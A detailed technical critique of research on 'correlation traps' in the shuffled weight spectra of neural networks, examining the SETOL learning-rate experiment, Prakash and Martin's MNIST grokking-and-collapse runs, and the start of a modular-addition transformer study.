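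Their objection is strongest for groups of moderate weights. With fifty entries of 25σ, no weight exceeds the threshold, but the shuffled spectrum may have a few eigenvalues past the edge. A count of large weights also misses a nonzero average, although comparing the mean with σ/(NM)^(1/4) detects it. The count also needs a sound estimate of σ. If one calculates σ from all the weights, a single weight of 1,000σ in a 1,000 by 1,000 layer raises the apparent threshold from 31.6σ to 44.7σ and hides an entry of 40σ. One has to estimate σ from the ordinary weights instead, for example from their median absolute value, which requires knowing roughly what shape their distribution has. WeightWatcher's method has a real advantage here, because fitting the bulk of the spectrum avoids that requirement.

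The obvious way to settle the matter is to report both the number of traps and the number of weights above the detachment threshold for the same layers. Prakash and Martin publish trap counts and histograms of the weights, including extreme values from an MNIST classifier, but they do not give the number of weights above the threshold. If the two counts agreed layer by layer, computing the shuffled spectrum would be a compute-intensive way to find very large weights. Where they differed, the layer's mean, its moderately large weights or the quality of the fit might explain why.

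## A small network trained with too large a learning rate

In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs produced a trap in a trained network by changing only the learning rate. They trained their networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of training examples, works out how each weight should change to reduce the error on them, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. The learning rate determines how far they move. At 32 times the default rate, a trap appeared and the network did worse on both its training examples and new ones.

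### The runs and their results

The network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. Its first layer, FC1, connects the 784 pixels of each image to 300 neurons. (Martin and Hinrichs list 768 inputs, but MNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels.) The second layer, FC2, connects those neurons to 100 more, and an output layer has one neuron for each digit. FC1 holds 88 per cent of the weights and largely determines how well the network performs. For a 784 by 300 matrix, the bulk edge is at 2.62σ².

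Martin and Hinrichs multiplied the default learning rate of 0.01 by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and kept the rate constant during each run. They trained five networks at each setting, each from a different random seed. They stopped a run when the training loss had not fallen by more than 0.0001 over three passes through the data, and kept the best weights. They plot the error rates but don't list them, so the table gives only the trends.

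| Learning rate | Error | WeightWatcher alpha of FC1 | Shuffled FC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.08 (1× to 8×) | Test error falls as the rate rises | Falls towards 2 | No spike |
| 0.16 (16×) | Lowest test error | Close to 2 | Largest eigenvalue at the bulk edge |
| 0.32 (32×) | Training and test error both rise sharply and vary more between runs | Below 2 | One eigenvalue outside the bulk |

The alpha of FC2 also fell towards 2 but never below it. At 32×, the unshuffled spectrum of FC1 was still heavy-tailed, unlike the noise-like spectrum of the VGG16 layer that Martin and Hinrichs use as their other example of a trap. They show one shuffled spectrum for 16× and one for 32×, but don't say how many of the five networks at 32× had a trap. They tried no learning rate between 0.16 and 0.32, so the trap could first appear anywhere in that range.

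A second series of runs kept the learning rate fixed and reduced the batch size from 32 to 1. The results were almost identical to those from raising the rate, with a batch size of 2 matching a 16× rate and a batch size of 1 matching 32×. This casts doubt on the appendix's statement that the program summed the loss over each batch. With a summed loss, each example would contribute as much to an update whatever the batch size, so smaller batches should have had much less effect. The results fit an averaged loss far better. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which was used, because summing the loss over batches of 32 would make every step 32 times as large as averaging it.

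### Shuffling W or shuffling WᵀW

Section 6.5 of *SETOL* reports the trap and says that Martin and Hinrichs shuffled the entries of WᵀW. Section 3.3.1 defines traps by shuffling W and then computing the spectrum. The two procedures give different results even when W is pure noise.

Each diagonal entry of X = WᵀW/N is the average squared weight in one column of W, so it is close to σ². Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of corresponding weights in two different columns. For noise, it is close to zero, with a standard deviation of σ²/√N. A noise matrix of FC1's size has 300 diagonal entries near σ² and 89,700 off-diagonal entries with a typical size of 0.036σ². Shuffling X would scatter the 300 large values over the whole matrix. Each row would receive one on average, but about six rows would receive four or more, and these clusters could produce outliers even if nothing was wrong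 with the layer. The shuffled matrix would also usually not be symmetric, so the Marchenko-Pastur law would not describe it.

Shuffling X can also preserve learned structure that shuffling W removes. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix W has +1 throughout its top half and −1 throughout its bottom half. Its columns are identical, so every entry of X is 1. Shuffling X therefore leaves its eigenvalue of 1,000 unchanged, while shuffling W reduces the largest eigenvalue to about 4.

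The wording in section 6.5 is probably a mistake. The plot's caption labels the shuffled matrix rand(W), and Martin and Hinrichs made the plot with WeightWatcher, which shuffles W. Martin (2026) also shuffles W itself in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*. The spike at 32× is therefore most likely a trap in the usual sense.

### A failure to fit the training data

Training error fell almost to zero at the lower learning rates but not at 32×, so the 32× run shows failed optimization rather than overfitting. In the networks that Prakash and Martin later studied, by contrast, traps appear while training accuracy is near perfect.

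Martin and Hinrichs suggest that the network entered a "glassy" state, by analogy with a physical system that gets stuck before reaching its lowest energy. A simpler possibility is that SGD, taking long steps of constant size, kept jumping across a minimum without settling into it, and the stopping rule then ended the run because the loss was no longer improving. Lowering the learning rate and continuing from the same weights would help distinguish the two explanations. If the steps were too long, training error should soon fall.

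*SETOL* calls a layer with an alpha below 2 over-regularized, and in its conclusion it interprets such layers as showing "over-regularization and/or overfitting". These terms usually describe opposite problems, because an over-regularized model is too constrained to fit even its training data. The 32× result fits the usual meaning of over-regularization better than it fits overfitting, although Martin and Hinrichs define over-regularization by alpha alone.

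A low alpha alone does not explain the failure. In another experiment, Martin and Hinrichs trained only FC1 and froze the other layers. FC1's alpha fell to about 1.7, yet training error reached almost zero at every learning rate. Test error could also keep falling after alpha fell below 2, though more slowly.

### How SETOL connects traps with poor performance

Martin and Hinrichs start from the idea of a typical weight matrix, which represents new data as well as the training data. They describe two ways a matrix can be atypical. It can have an unusually large mean, which they associate with a trap (section 3.3.1), or an unusually large variance, which they associate with an alpha below 2 (section 3.3.2).

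The connection between alpha and variance follows from the identity that the average eigenvalue equals the average squared weight. If the density of large eigenvalues falls off as λ^(−α), their contribution to the average is

∫ λ · λ^(−α) dλ = ∫ λ^(1−α) dλ

As the upper limit grows, this integral stays finite only if α is greater than 2. If α is 2 or less, a tail with no upper limit would have an infinite average eigenvalue, and the weights would need infinite variance. In a real layer, the average and the variance are both finite, but a few of the largest eigenvalues can account for most of the total squared weight.

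The link between traps and the mean is less certain. Martin and Hinrichs write that a trap implies an unusually large mean, but they also list extreme entries as a cause, and a single extreme entry can produce a spike while barely changing the mean. The starting weights of FC1 have a standard deviation of about 0.043. If that stayed the same, a trap would require either a shift of about 0.002 in every weight or a single weight of about 0.95. Training at a high learning rate probably increases the standard deviation, which would raise both figures in proportion. Martin and Hinrichs don't report the mean or the largest weight of the layer with the trap, so the cause of the trap is unclear.

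A high learning rate could plausibly shift the mean of the layer's weights. The gradient for the weight between pixel i and neuron j is δⱼxᵢ, where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness and δⱼ measures how the loss responds to that neuron's input. Martin and Hinrichs scale brightness to between 0 and 1, so xᵢ is never negative. One image therefore moves all of a neuron's incoming weights in the same direction, except those from black pixels, which don't change. The layer's mean drifts if most neurons' weights move the same way over many steps. If they move in different directions, the shifts largely cancel in the mean, and the shuffle scatters what remains.

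Large steps could also produce extreme entries. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) proves that the distribution of the weights can converge to a heavy-tailed one, depending on the learning rate, the batch size, the dimension and the curvature of the loss. A model with one weight w shows how. Suppose it predicts y as wx, where x is a standard normal input and y contains some noise. With a squared loss and one example per step, SGD changes the weight to

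(1 − ηx²)w + ηxy

where η is the learning rate. Most inputs shrink the old weight, but an unusually large x makes the factor 1 − ηx² less than −1 and enlarges it. A run of such inputs multiplies the weight several times over. The long-run distribution then has a power-law tail whose exponent μ satisfies

E|1 − ηx²|^μ = 1

where E denotes the average over x. Solving this shows that μ falls below 4 when η exceeds about 0.38, and below 2 when η exceeds 2/3. An exponent of 4 is the boundary below which independent entries produce spikes in large matrices. Averaging over a batch makes extreme factors rarer, so the learning rate has to be higher to have the same effect. For batches of 32, the exponent reaches 2 only at a rate of about 1.9. The model is much simpler than FC1, where one example changes many weights together, so these rates do not carry over. It does show why small batches and large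 steps might both lead to extreme weights.

### What the experiment shows about cause

Martin and Hinrichs suggest two ways a trap and poor learning might be related. An unwanted large eigenvalue may disrupt the build-up of useful correlations in the layer. Alternatively, SGD may fail to find usable correlations and leave behind large entries or other spurious patterns. They also allow that the mean may shift harmlessly, because nothing in training controls it. They write that a trap "may cause, or be caused by" the over-regularization that takes alpha below 2.

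Martin and Hinrichs reset the starting weights and random seeds for each setting, so the change in learning rate must ultimately be responsible for the trap, the low alpha and the loss of accuracy. But because all three effects follow from the same change, the experiment can't show whether any of them causes another. The batch-size runs don't settle this either, because with an averaged loss, a smaller batch has much the same effect as a higher learning rate, so those runs largely repeat the same intervention.

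Testing whether the trap does harm would require changing it while leaving the rest of the network alone. One could centre the weights of FC1 or replace its extreme entries, whichever removes the spike, and then measure accuracy again. Unchanged accuracy would suggest that the finished network does not depend on the trap, though the trap could still have interfered earlier in training. Counting traps after every pass through the data would help with that question, because a trap must appear before any harm it causes.

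Martin has since repeated that a trap can spoil the estimate of alpha, but he also writes that a smooth, heavy-tailed spectrum can have an alpha below 2 without any trap. An alpha below 2 at 32× could therefore reflect a real change in the tail, a power-law fit disturbed by the trap, or both. Refitting alpha after removing the cause of the spike would help to tell these apart.

### Large learning rates can also produce useful spikes

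In the runs by Martin and Hinrichs, every increase in the learning rate except the last improved test accuracy. Wang, Engel and colleagues had already found in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2023) that a high learning rate can help a network learn and leave a spike in its unshuffled weight matrix.

Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer network on artificial data, so they knew what it should learn. It had 1,000 inputs, 1,500 hidden neurons and 2,000 training examples. The correct output depended mainly on the input's component along one fixed direction, β, with a small additional term and some noise. At an SGD learning rate of 0.1, the bulk of the weight spectrum stayed as it was at initialization, and the test error was 0.369. At a rate of 22, one eigenvalue left the bulk and the test error fell to 0.238. (These rates are not comparable with those in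 *SETOL*, because this network divides its signals by the square roots of its layer widths, which makes the gradients much smaller.) Only the network trained at the higher rate had a lower error than the benchmark, a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights, which had an error of 0.319.

Wang and colleagues then trained the same network at a series of learning rates between roughly 4 and 12, each time until the training loss fell below 10⁻⁵. Below a threshold rate, the largest eigenvalue stayed at the bulk edge and its singular vector aligned only weakly with β, while above it the eigenvalue separated from the bulk and the vector aligned with β. All these networks fitted their training data, unlike the *SETOL* network at 32×.

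Wang and colleagues did not shuffle their matrices, but shuffling would almost certainly have removed this spike, because the direction β is spread over the inputs with a balance of positive and negative coordinates, like the pattern that shuffling removed from the matrices built by hand.

Later theory explains the threshold. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, analyse a linear network that learns a rank-one target matrix of strength 1. One training step of size ε multiplies the old weights by 1 − ε and adds ε times the target. It therefore shrinks the noise as it strengthens the signal. For an N by D matrix whose starting weights have variance σ_W²/D, their condition for a spike simplifies to

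ε > |1 − ε| · σ_W · (N/D)^(1/4)

This is the detachment threshold applied to the weights after the step. In a square layer with σ_W = 1, a spike appears after one step if ε is greater than 1/2. The weights overshoot the target if ε is greater than 1, and training diverges if ε is greater than 2.

Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, derive a more general condition that allows the learned directions to depend on the random starting weights. Their theory captures the main features of wide image classifiers trained on the ten-class data set CIFAR-10. They find that when a network has many outputs, as in language models or classifiers with many classes, training reshapes the whole bulk instead of producing just a few outliers. A threshold for a single spike is therefore more useful for a digit classifier than for a language model.

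Park and colleagues also find a region of large steps and small initial weights that more closely resembles the *SETOL* failure. Training there either becomes unstable or produces spurious isolated eigenvalues whose vectors do not align with the target. They find these spikes in unshuffled matrices, so the spikes are not necessarily correlation traps. A diffuse spike with balanced signs would disappear in the shuffle, as would the useful spike of Wang and colleagues.

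## An MNIST classifier trained for ten million steps

The *SETOL* network with a trap did badly on its training images as well as on new ones. Prakash and Martin studied a digit classifier that fits its training images almost perfectly, learns to recognize new ones, and then loses much of that ability. They published three accounts of this experiment, in June 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. The experiment is their most detailed evidence that traps accompany overfitting, but the accounts disagree on several points, and some of the statistics are inconsistent with each other.

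### The network and its training

The training set has 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, and the test set is the standard 10,000. The network has three linear layers. The first connects the 784 pixels to 200 neurons, the second connects those to another 200, and the third connects these to ten outputs, one for each digit. A ReLU after each of the first two layers replaces negative values with zero. The loss is the squared difference between the ten outputs and their targets, which are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others.

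Prakash and Martin trained the network with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. A weight with tiny gradients can therefore move about as fast as one with large gradients, typically by up to the learning rate (here 0.0005) at each step. With batches of 200 images, ten million steps are two million passes through the training set. The calculations used 64-bit arithmetic and took about 11 hours on one graphics card. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, was off in the main runs and set to 0.01 in a comparison run.

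The small training set and the multiplication of the starting weights by 8 are both meant to induce grokking. Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced this combination in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), cutting the MNIST training set to 1,000 images and multiplying the starting weights by a constant above 1. By default, PyTorch draws the weights of a layer with n inputs from a uniform distribution with standard deviation 1/√(3n). Multiplying by 8 gives a standard deviation of about 0.165 in the first layer and 0.327 in the other two.

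Large starting weights delay generalization because a network with large weights can fit a small training set in ways that fail on new images. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark compare training and test losses at different weight norms (the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights). The two losses rise and fall together when there is plenty of data, but with little data they differ at norms above a certain size. A network that starts above that size can fit its training images long before it generalizes. On this account, it groks once weight decay has brought its norm down.

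That can't be the whole explanation, because Prakash and Martin's main runs grok without weight decay while the norm rises. *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024) also reports grokking on MNIST with starting weights multiplied by 8 and no explicit weight decay. In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) added a term to the loss that rewards larger weights, and the network still grokked as its norm increased. But Golechha stopped after 100,000 steps, a hundredth of the length of Prakash and Martin's runs, so could not have seen what happens after the first million.

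### Accuracy, traps and alpha

Training accuracy rises steeply after about 100 steps and levels off between 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy is still low at that point and peaks at about one million steps. In the runs without weight decay, test accuracy then falls while training accuracy stays near perfect. The table combines the trap counts and alphas from the February paper. Prakash and Martin exclude the output layer from both.

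| | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, no decay | Low | Highest | About 50% |
| Traps in first layer, no decay | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| Traps in second layer, no decay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Traps in first layer, with decay | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Traps in second layer, with decay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alpha of first layer, no decay | 5.0 ± 0.7 | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
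| Alpha of second layer, no decay | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |

The traps distinguish the early period of low test accuracy from the late one, but the count in the first layer is uncertain. It averages 7.5 with a very wide spread of 5.6, and Prakash and Martin don't say whether the spread comes from different seeds, shuffles or checkpoints (saved copies of the network). They list a single random seed in their settings. In the May paper, they write that other seeds produced the same three phases, with the collapse beginning at somewhat different steps, but they give no trap counts for those seeds.

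A trap would be most useful if it appeared before test accuracy fell. The February paper includes some evidence that one does, in a shuffled spectrum from "right before collapse" that already has a single large spike. In the plot of average trap counts, which has lower resolution, the count rises at the same time as accuracy falls.

The evidence for alpha as a warning is weaker. Prakash and Martin write in one passage that an alpha below 2 foreshadows the collapse, but in others that alpha falls below 2 just after accuracy has dropped and a little after the traps appear. They also say the average alpha at peak accuracy is about 2, in line with Martin's theory, but their table gives 2.9 ± 0.2. Alpha still falls a lot from there, to 1.1 by the end of training, even if the network does not perform best at 2.

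### Differences between the three versions

The emphasis has shifted from alpha to traps. Prakash and Martin argued in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, the workshop version of the first account, that alpha alone distinguishes all three phases, and that an alpha below 2 and the appearance of traps "invariably" signal the collapse. In February 2026 they made traps the primary signal and alpha a secondary one. The May paper is about traps and does not use alpha in its analysis of this network.

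A change in the reported trap counts affects the main claim. The June 2025 table lists one trap in each layer at peak test accuracy without weight decay. The February and May tables list none, and the other entries are the same. If the June figures were right, the network would have had traps at its best, and a single trap would be either an early warning or a false alarm. Prakash and Martin don't explain the correction.

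The later figure seems more reliable, at least for the first layer. According to the June text, neither layer had traps before the collapse, and a separate table in that version lists zero traps for the first layer at peak accuracy. The second layer has no such cross-check. A trap could also appear shortly after the peak but before accuracy visibly drops, so choosing a slightly different checkpoint could change the count from zero to one.

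The versions also differ on how far test accuracy falls. In the February abstract, Prakash and Martin write that it collapses "back to chance". Chance is about 0.1 with ten equally common digits, but in their plot and its caption, test accuracy falls only to about 0.5. The May paper's description of a substantial drop fits the data, because a network that still classifies about half of new images correctly has kept much of what it learned.

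### With weight decay

With a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.01, AdamW shrinks every weight by five parts in a million at each step. A weight that gets no other updates loses half its size in about 139,000 steps, a short time in a run of ten million. Weights can stay large only if the gradient keeps pushing them away from zero. The most extreme weight that Prakash and Martin report without decay is −14.78. Holding a weight there against the decay would take updates away from zero that average about 15 per cent of the learning rate per step.

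In this run, test accuracy fell slightly after its peak, then stayed close to that peak for a long time. Alpha also levelled off near 2. The first layer ended with two traps instead of 7.5, and the second layer with one, as before. Prakash and Martin conclude that the number of traps reflects how severe the collapse is as well as its onset.

That conclusion rests entirely on the first layer, because the second layer has one trap whether the network collapses or barely gets worse. The two training settings also differ in more than the number of traps. Weight decay limits the overall norm and removes many moderately large weights that would not produce spikes after shuffling, and any of these changes might protect accuracy. The comparison does show that a network can have three traps and still perform close to its best, so traps alone are not a reason to reject a model.

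### The rescaling control

Prakash and Martin also wanted to rule out the overall size of the weights as the explanation for traps. For a saved network, this requires no experiment, because rescaling a matrix multiplies its eigenvalues and its bulk edge by the same factor.

They may have run a more informative control, but their two descriptions of it differ. In the February appendix, they change "the rescaling alpha" (not WeightWatcher alpha) to 4, which appears to mean that they multiplied the starting weights by 4 instead of 8 and trained again. In the May appendix, they present the same numbers as measurements on altered checkpoints. New training runs seem more likely, because the boundaries between the phases moved. Test accuracy now peaked between 50,000 and 500,000 steps and fell afterwards.

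The reported norm fits neither a factor of 4 nor a factor of 8. With PyTorch's default weights and biases, this network starts with a norm of about 11.7, so a factor of 4 should give about 47. Prakash and Martin report 17.5 for the first phase, with no measurable variation, which is a factor of about 1.5. In that phase the network had a training accuracy of only 73 per cent and a test accuracy of 49 per cent, so it had not yet reached the stage where a network fits its training images but fails on new ones.

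Whatever they changed, the later phases resemble those of the main runs. Average test accuracy fell from 89 per cent in the second phase, which had no traps, to 62 per cent in the third, which had traps in every layer. This is a second example of the same pattern, but it is less convincing as evidence that the norm does not explain the collapse, because the average norm rose along with the traps, from 17.5 in the first phase and 16.8 in the second to 27.6 in the third.

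The control is also the only MNIST experiment for which they report traps in the output layer, if the three layers in the table are the three linear layers in order. That layer averages 5.5 traps, but it is a 200 by 10 matrix with only ten eigenvalues, so more than half of them would count as outliers. A curve derived for very large matrices can't be fitted reliably to ten eigenvalues, especially when most of them supposedly lie outside it, so this average is best ignored. Without it, the average across layers falls from 4.6 traps to 4.1.

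### Rival measures of grokking

Prakash and Martin compared traps with the weight norm and with three measures that Golechha proposed for following a network through grokking:

- Activation sparsity is the fraction of a layer's neuron outputs that fall below a small threshold. In Golechha's experiments, it levelled off just before test accuracy rose.
- Absolute weight entropy is −Σ|Wᵢⱼ| log|Wᵢⱼ|, summed over the layer. It fell sharply as the network generalized.
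- Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the output probabilities change when a random 10 per cent of the weights become zero. Golechha associates a low value with a stable solution.

Activation sparsity, circuit complexity and the weight norm all change when the network groks, but Prakash and Martin found that none of them clearly identifies the later collapse. Activation sparsity keeps rising and has a similar value at peak accuracy and in the collapsed network. Circuit complexity stays almost flat until some noise at the very end. Without weight decay, the weight norm keeps rising. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that sparsity and complexity change somewhat around the collapse, but someone who saw only those curves couldn't tell whether the network was getting better or worse.

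The two measures that depend only on weights are sums over every weight, so they don't detect a few extreme ones. At initialization, the first layer's absolute weight entropy is about 39,000 (using natural logarithms). Adding one weight of −14.78 changes that by about 40, or 0.1 per cent, and raises the norm of the whole network by about 1 per cent. But the same weight produces a spike in a shuffled spectrum.

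This makes the comparison rather favorable to the trap count. The natural alternative is another statistic that is sensitive to extreme weights, such as the largest absolute weight divided by the standard deviation, or the kurtosis (the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance). The starting weights have a kurtosis of 1.8, as any uniform distribution does, and a single weight of −14.78 would raise the first layer's to about 370. Like the trap count, kurtosis needs no training or test data, and it takes one pass through the weights. Prakash and Martin did not include such a measure, so the experiment doesn't show whether counting traps adds any information beyond what it provides.

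### Which weights could cause the traps?

The February paper gives the approximate ends of each layer's weight distribution after the collapse. Readers can compare these values with the detachment threshold, the size at which a single weight starts to produce a spike. The table uses the starting standard deviations because Prakash and Martin don't publish the trained ones, which may differ.

| Layer | Extreme weights | In standard deviations | Detachment threshold |
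|---|---|---|---|
| First (784 by 200) | −14.78 and 5.67 | 90 and 34 | 19.9 |
| Second (200 by 200) | −4.68 and 1.11 | 14.3 and 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Output (200 by 10) | −1.61 and 2.56 | 4.9 and 7.8 | 6.7 |

In the first layer, both extreme entries are large enough in magnitude to produce a trap. The larger one alone should give an eigenvalue about five times the bulk edge. Unless training has greatly increased the spread of the ordinary weights, extreme entries explain at least some of this layer's traps.

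The explanation is much less secure for the second layer. A weight of 14.3σ barely passes the threshold, and its predicted eigenvalue is 4.00σ², indistinguishable from the bulk edge. It could produce a clear spike only if the other weights have become less spread out during training. If they have become more spread out, which is plausible in a run whose norm keeps growing, the weight falls below the threshold. The layer's one trap might then come from several large weights near −4.68, or from a nonzero average weight, for which 0.023 would be enough. The layer's inputs come from ReLU functions and, like pixel brightness, are never negative, so its average weight could drift in the same way as the first layer's in the *SETOL* network.

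In the conclusions of both the June 2025 and February 2026 versions, Prakash and Martin write that traps cause a large shift in the mean of the weights. But their extreme weights barely move the mean. A single weight of −14.78 among the 156,800 in the first layer moves it by 0.00009, whereas the mean would have to be about 0.008 to produce a spike. Reaching that would take almost 90 such weights with the same sign, and each would already have produced its own trap. In the second layer, a weight of −4.68 moves the mean by 0.0001, about a two-hundredth of what is needed. The May paper's conclusion no longer mentions a mean shift. A nonzero mean could still have caused the second layer's trap, but Prakash and Martin don't report the mean of either layer.

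A long random walk can't explain the extreme weights either. Ten million full-sized steps in random directions would typically move a weight about 1.6 from its starting point. A weight that starts between −0.29 and 0.29 needs the equivalent of about 29,000 full steps in one direction to reach −14.78, so something in the training data or the optimizer must have kept pushing it that way.

One candidate is a pixel that is bright in only a few training images. The gradients of its weights are zero for all the other images, but AdamW scales up the rare nonzero ones, so the weights can still grow quickly. A large weight on such a pixel could help the network fit those few images without helping it recognize digits in general. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to check because each first-layer weight belongs to a known pixel.

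### The reported eigenvalues and test statistics

Prakash and Martin illustrate traps with two spectra of shuffled weight matrices, one from just before the collapse and one from the end of training. They label both as the second layer and place the largest trap at about 10^6.5, or 3.2 million. A 200 by 200 matrix with weights in the reported range cannot have an eigenvalue that large. Even if all 40,000 weights were as large as 4.68, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N would add up to only about 4,400. Without the division by N, they would add up to about 876,000, which is still too small.

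The number makes sense if the largest trap is at 6.5 and the power of ten comes from misreading the plot's axis. The fitted σ is about 1 before the collapse, six times the starting standard deviation of the first layer's weights, so WeightWatcher must have rescaled the eigenvalues. If it set their average to 1, the 200 eigenvalues add up to 200. There is one trap just before the collapse, and if it is at 6.5, the other 199 eigenvalues have an average of 0.972 and a σ of 0.986, close to the reported fit of 0.988.

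The spectrum from the end of training also agrees. With a fitted σ of 0.949 and nine traps, the remaining 191 eigenvalues add up to about 172, which leaves about 28 for the traps. If the largest trap is 6.5, the other eight average 2.7. Prakash and Martin give a range from "10^2.x" to 10^6.5. Without the powers of ten, the range is from a little over 2 to 6.5, which is consistent with that average.

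These figures also suggest that the plots show the first layer. For a 784 by 200 matrix with a σ of 0.949, the bulk edge is at 2.04, just below the smallest traps. For the 200 by 200 layer, it would be at 3.6, and most of these eigenvalues would lie inside the bulk. The p-value for the second plot also matches the one listed for the first layer elsewhere in the paper. If the weight of −14.78 caused the trap at 6.5, the ordinary weights of the trained layer have a standard deviation of about 0.22, a third larger than at the start. The weight is still 68 standard deviations from zero and well above the threshold.

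On this reading, the traps in the first layer are real, but far less extreme than an eigenvalue in the millions. The largest is about three times the bulk edge, and most of the others are within 50 per cent of the edge. Some of the smaller ones may appear in some shuffles and not in others, which could explain part of the wide spread in the counts.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test indicates a poor fit, as it did for the spectrum just before the collapse. Prakash and Martin report a distance of 0.304 for the collapsed first layer, but nine traps among 200 eigenvalues can account for at most 9/200, or 0.045. If the test compared the two distributions as described, the rest of the distance must come from a mismatch in the bulk.

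They may also have run the test incorrectly. A distance of 0.304 over 200 independent values has a p-value of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but they report 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to roughly 60 values. They could have applied the test to something other than the eigenvalues, such as histogram bins. They also give the fitted σ as 0.949 in a table and as about 2 in the text below it. The table's value is more likely to be right because it agrees with the trap sizes. In any case, the trap count is better evidence than this test, because the standard p-value assumes independent observations, and the eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another and so are spaced much more evenly than independent values would be.

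### Digit-shaped weights

Each neuron in the first layer has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, which form a 28 by 28 image. Prakash and Martin plotted these images for the neurons that contribute most to the layer's leading singular vectors. Before grokking, the images look like noise, and at peak accuracy they are still diffuse. After the collapse, some look clearly like digits.

The layer's leading singular vector on the pixel side changes similarly. It starts as noise, becomes a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and ends up resembling an 8. For the second and third layers, Prakash and Martin multiplied the leading vectors back through the earlier weight matrices to obtain images, which also sharpened into digit shapes. They conclude that the network has memorized particular prototypes from its training data, which they call "prototype overfitting".

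The pictures show that the weights changed in a way related to the digits, but they don't identify a memorized image. An 8 shares strokes with other digits, including 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a vector that combines many images could also look like an 8. A direct test would compare each pattern with all 1,000 training images and a similar number of test images. If the network had stored one particular training image, the pattern should match that image much better than any other image of the same digit. Prakash and Martin report no such comparison.

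It is also unclear how these patterns relate to the traps. The patterns come from the unshuffled matrix, and a digit shape involves many pixels, whereas one extreme weight would appear in the same kind of picture as a single bright or dark dot. A neuron could contain a clear digit template made entirely of weights below the detachment threshold, and shuffling would erase it completely. An extreme weight that produces a trap also need not belong to any recognizable shape.

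Prakash and Martin partly accept this. In the May paper, they describe the shuffled trap as a diagnostic of "atypical amplitude disorder", distinct from the learned pattern. They map the trap back to the original arrangement of the weights to identify which direction of the layer is involved, and find that rows with digit-like patterns overlap strongly with the mapped directions. This supports a link between the traps and the patterns in this network, but not a general rule that traps contain memorized examples.

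### A preference for the digit 5

The collapsed network classifies too many test images as 5. Prakash and Martin investigated this with inputs that contain no digits. First they shuffled the pixels of each test image separately, which preserves the brightness values but destroys the shape. Most of the predictions fell into a few classes, especially 5. Then they used random Gaussian inputs with the same mean and variance as MNIST images. The network classified almost all of them as 5, with nearly the same confidence each time.

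They interpret this as a "norm-based prototype collapse", in which the network responds mainly to the overall magnitude of its input (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values). The network must also use other information, because it still classifies many ordinary test images correctly and its confusions remain partly structured. Their claim describes a tendency that becomes visible when the shape is missing.

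The Gaussian test can't establish that magnitude controls the predictions, because it hardly varies the magnitude. With 784 independent pixels, the norms of the inputs typically differ from their average by only about 2.5 per cent. Almost any network would probably give nearly constant confidence on statistically identical noise. The shuffled images vary in magnitude, but also in average brightness, and the two are hard to separate. One could test the explanation by multiplying all the pixel values of a single image by a range of factors and checking whether the predicted digit changes.

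A comparison with the network at peak accuracy is also missing. A classifier has to choose a digit even for pure noise, and a good one might also choose the same digit nearly every time. If the network already preferred 5 on Gaussian inputs at one million steps, the preference would have little to do with the collapse. It is also unclear why the leading vector looks like an 8 while the predictions favour 5.

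### Replacing the trap

The most direct evidence that a trap affects this network comes from an experiment in which Prakash and Martin replaced the first-layer direction corresponding to a trap with a matched random vector and left the rest of the network unchanged. The bias towards 5 on test images became much weaker, so the part of the weights identified through the trap clearly contributes to the network's mistakes. The learning-rate experiment did not change the trap independently of the training, so the trap could have been a by-product there.

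A weaker preference for 5 doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because the network may now misclassify some 5s it had classified correctly, and may move other images from one wrong digit to another. Prakash and Martin measure accuracy separately, along with how much the outputs change, and find that removing a trap often makes the network worse. A useful control would be to replace an equally strong direction unrelated to any trap. If that reduced the bias just as much, the weaker preference for 5 would show only that the collapsed network is sensitive to large changes in its first layer.

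When the researchers removed a localized trap and continued training, the trap typically came back. They infer that the data, loss and optimizer together keep favouring the same direction, so the trap is unlikely to be a one-time numerical accident. They don't report how many steps the trap took to return or how often it didn't.

The trap might return because the network can't fit a few difficult training images without the large weights. In that case, training accuracy on those images should drop immediately after the removal and recover as the trap returns. Alternatively, AdamW might make the same weights large again even though they contribute almost nothing to the fit, since it can turn very small gradients into large steps. Training accuracy would then stay near perfect throughout, and weight decay or a lower learning rate late in training should prevent the trap from returning.

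## A modular-addition transformer and the question of numerical failure

The extreme weights in the MNIST network may have come from overfitting or from the way AdamW turns tiny gradients into large steps. Both explanations are also possible in Prakash and Martin's second experiment, which trains a small transformer on modular addition. Its test accuracy, too, falls late in training as traps appear. Rounding errors are another possible cause, because the transformer almost certainly used a loss function whose gradients can round to zero once a network becomes very confident.

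### The network and its three phases

The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the rest form the test set. It is a transformer with one layer and no LayerNorm, a step that rescales the vectors inside most transformers. Each input has three tokens: the two numbers and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of 128 values. Four attention heads move information from the two numbers to the equals sign, 512 ReLU neurons process that information, and an unembedding matrix turns the result into a score, or logit, for each possible answer.

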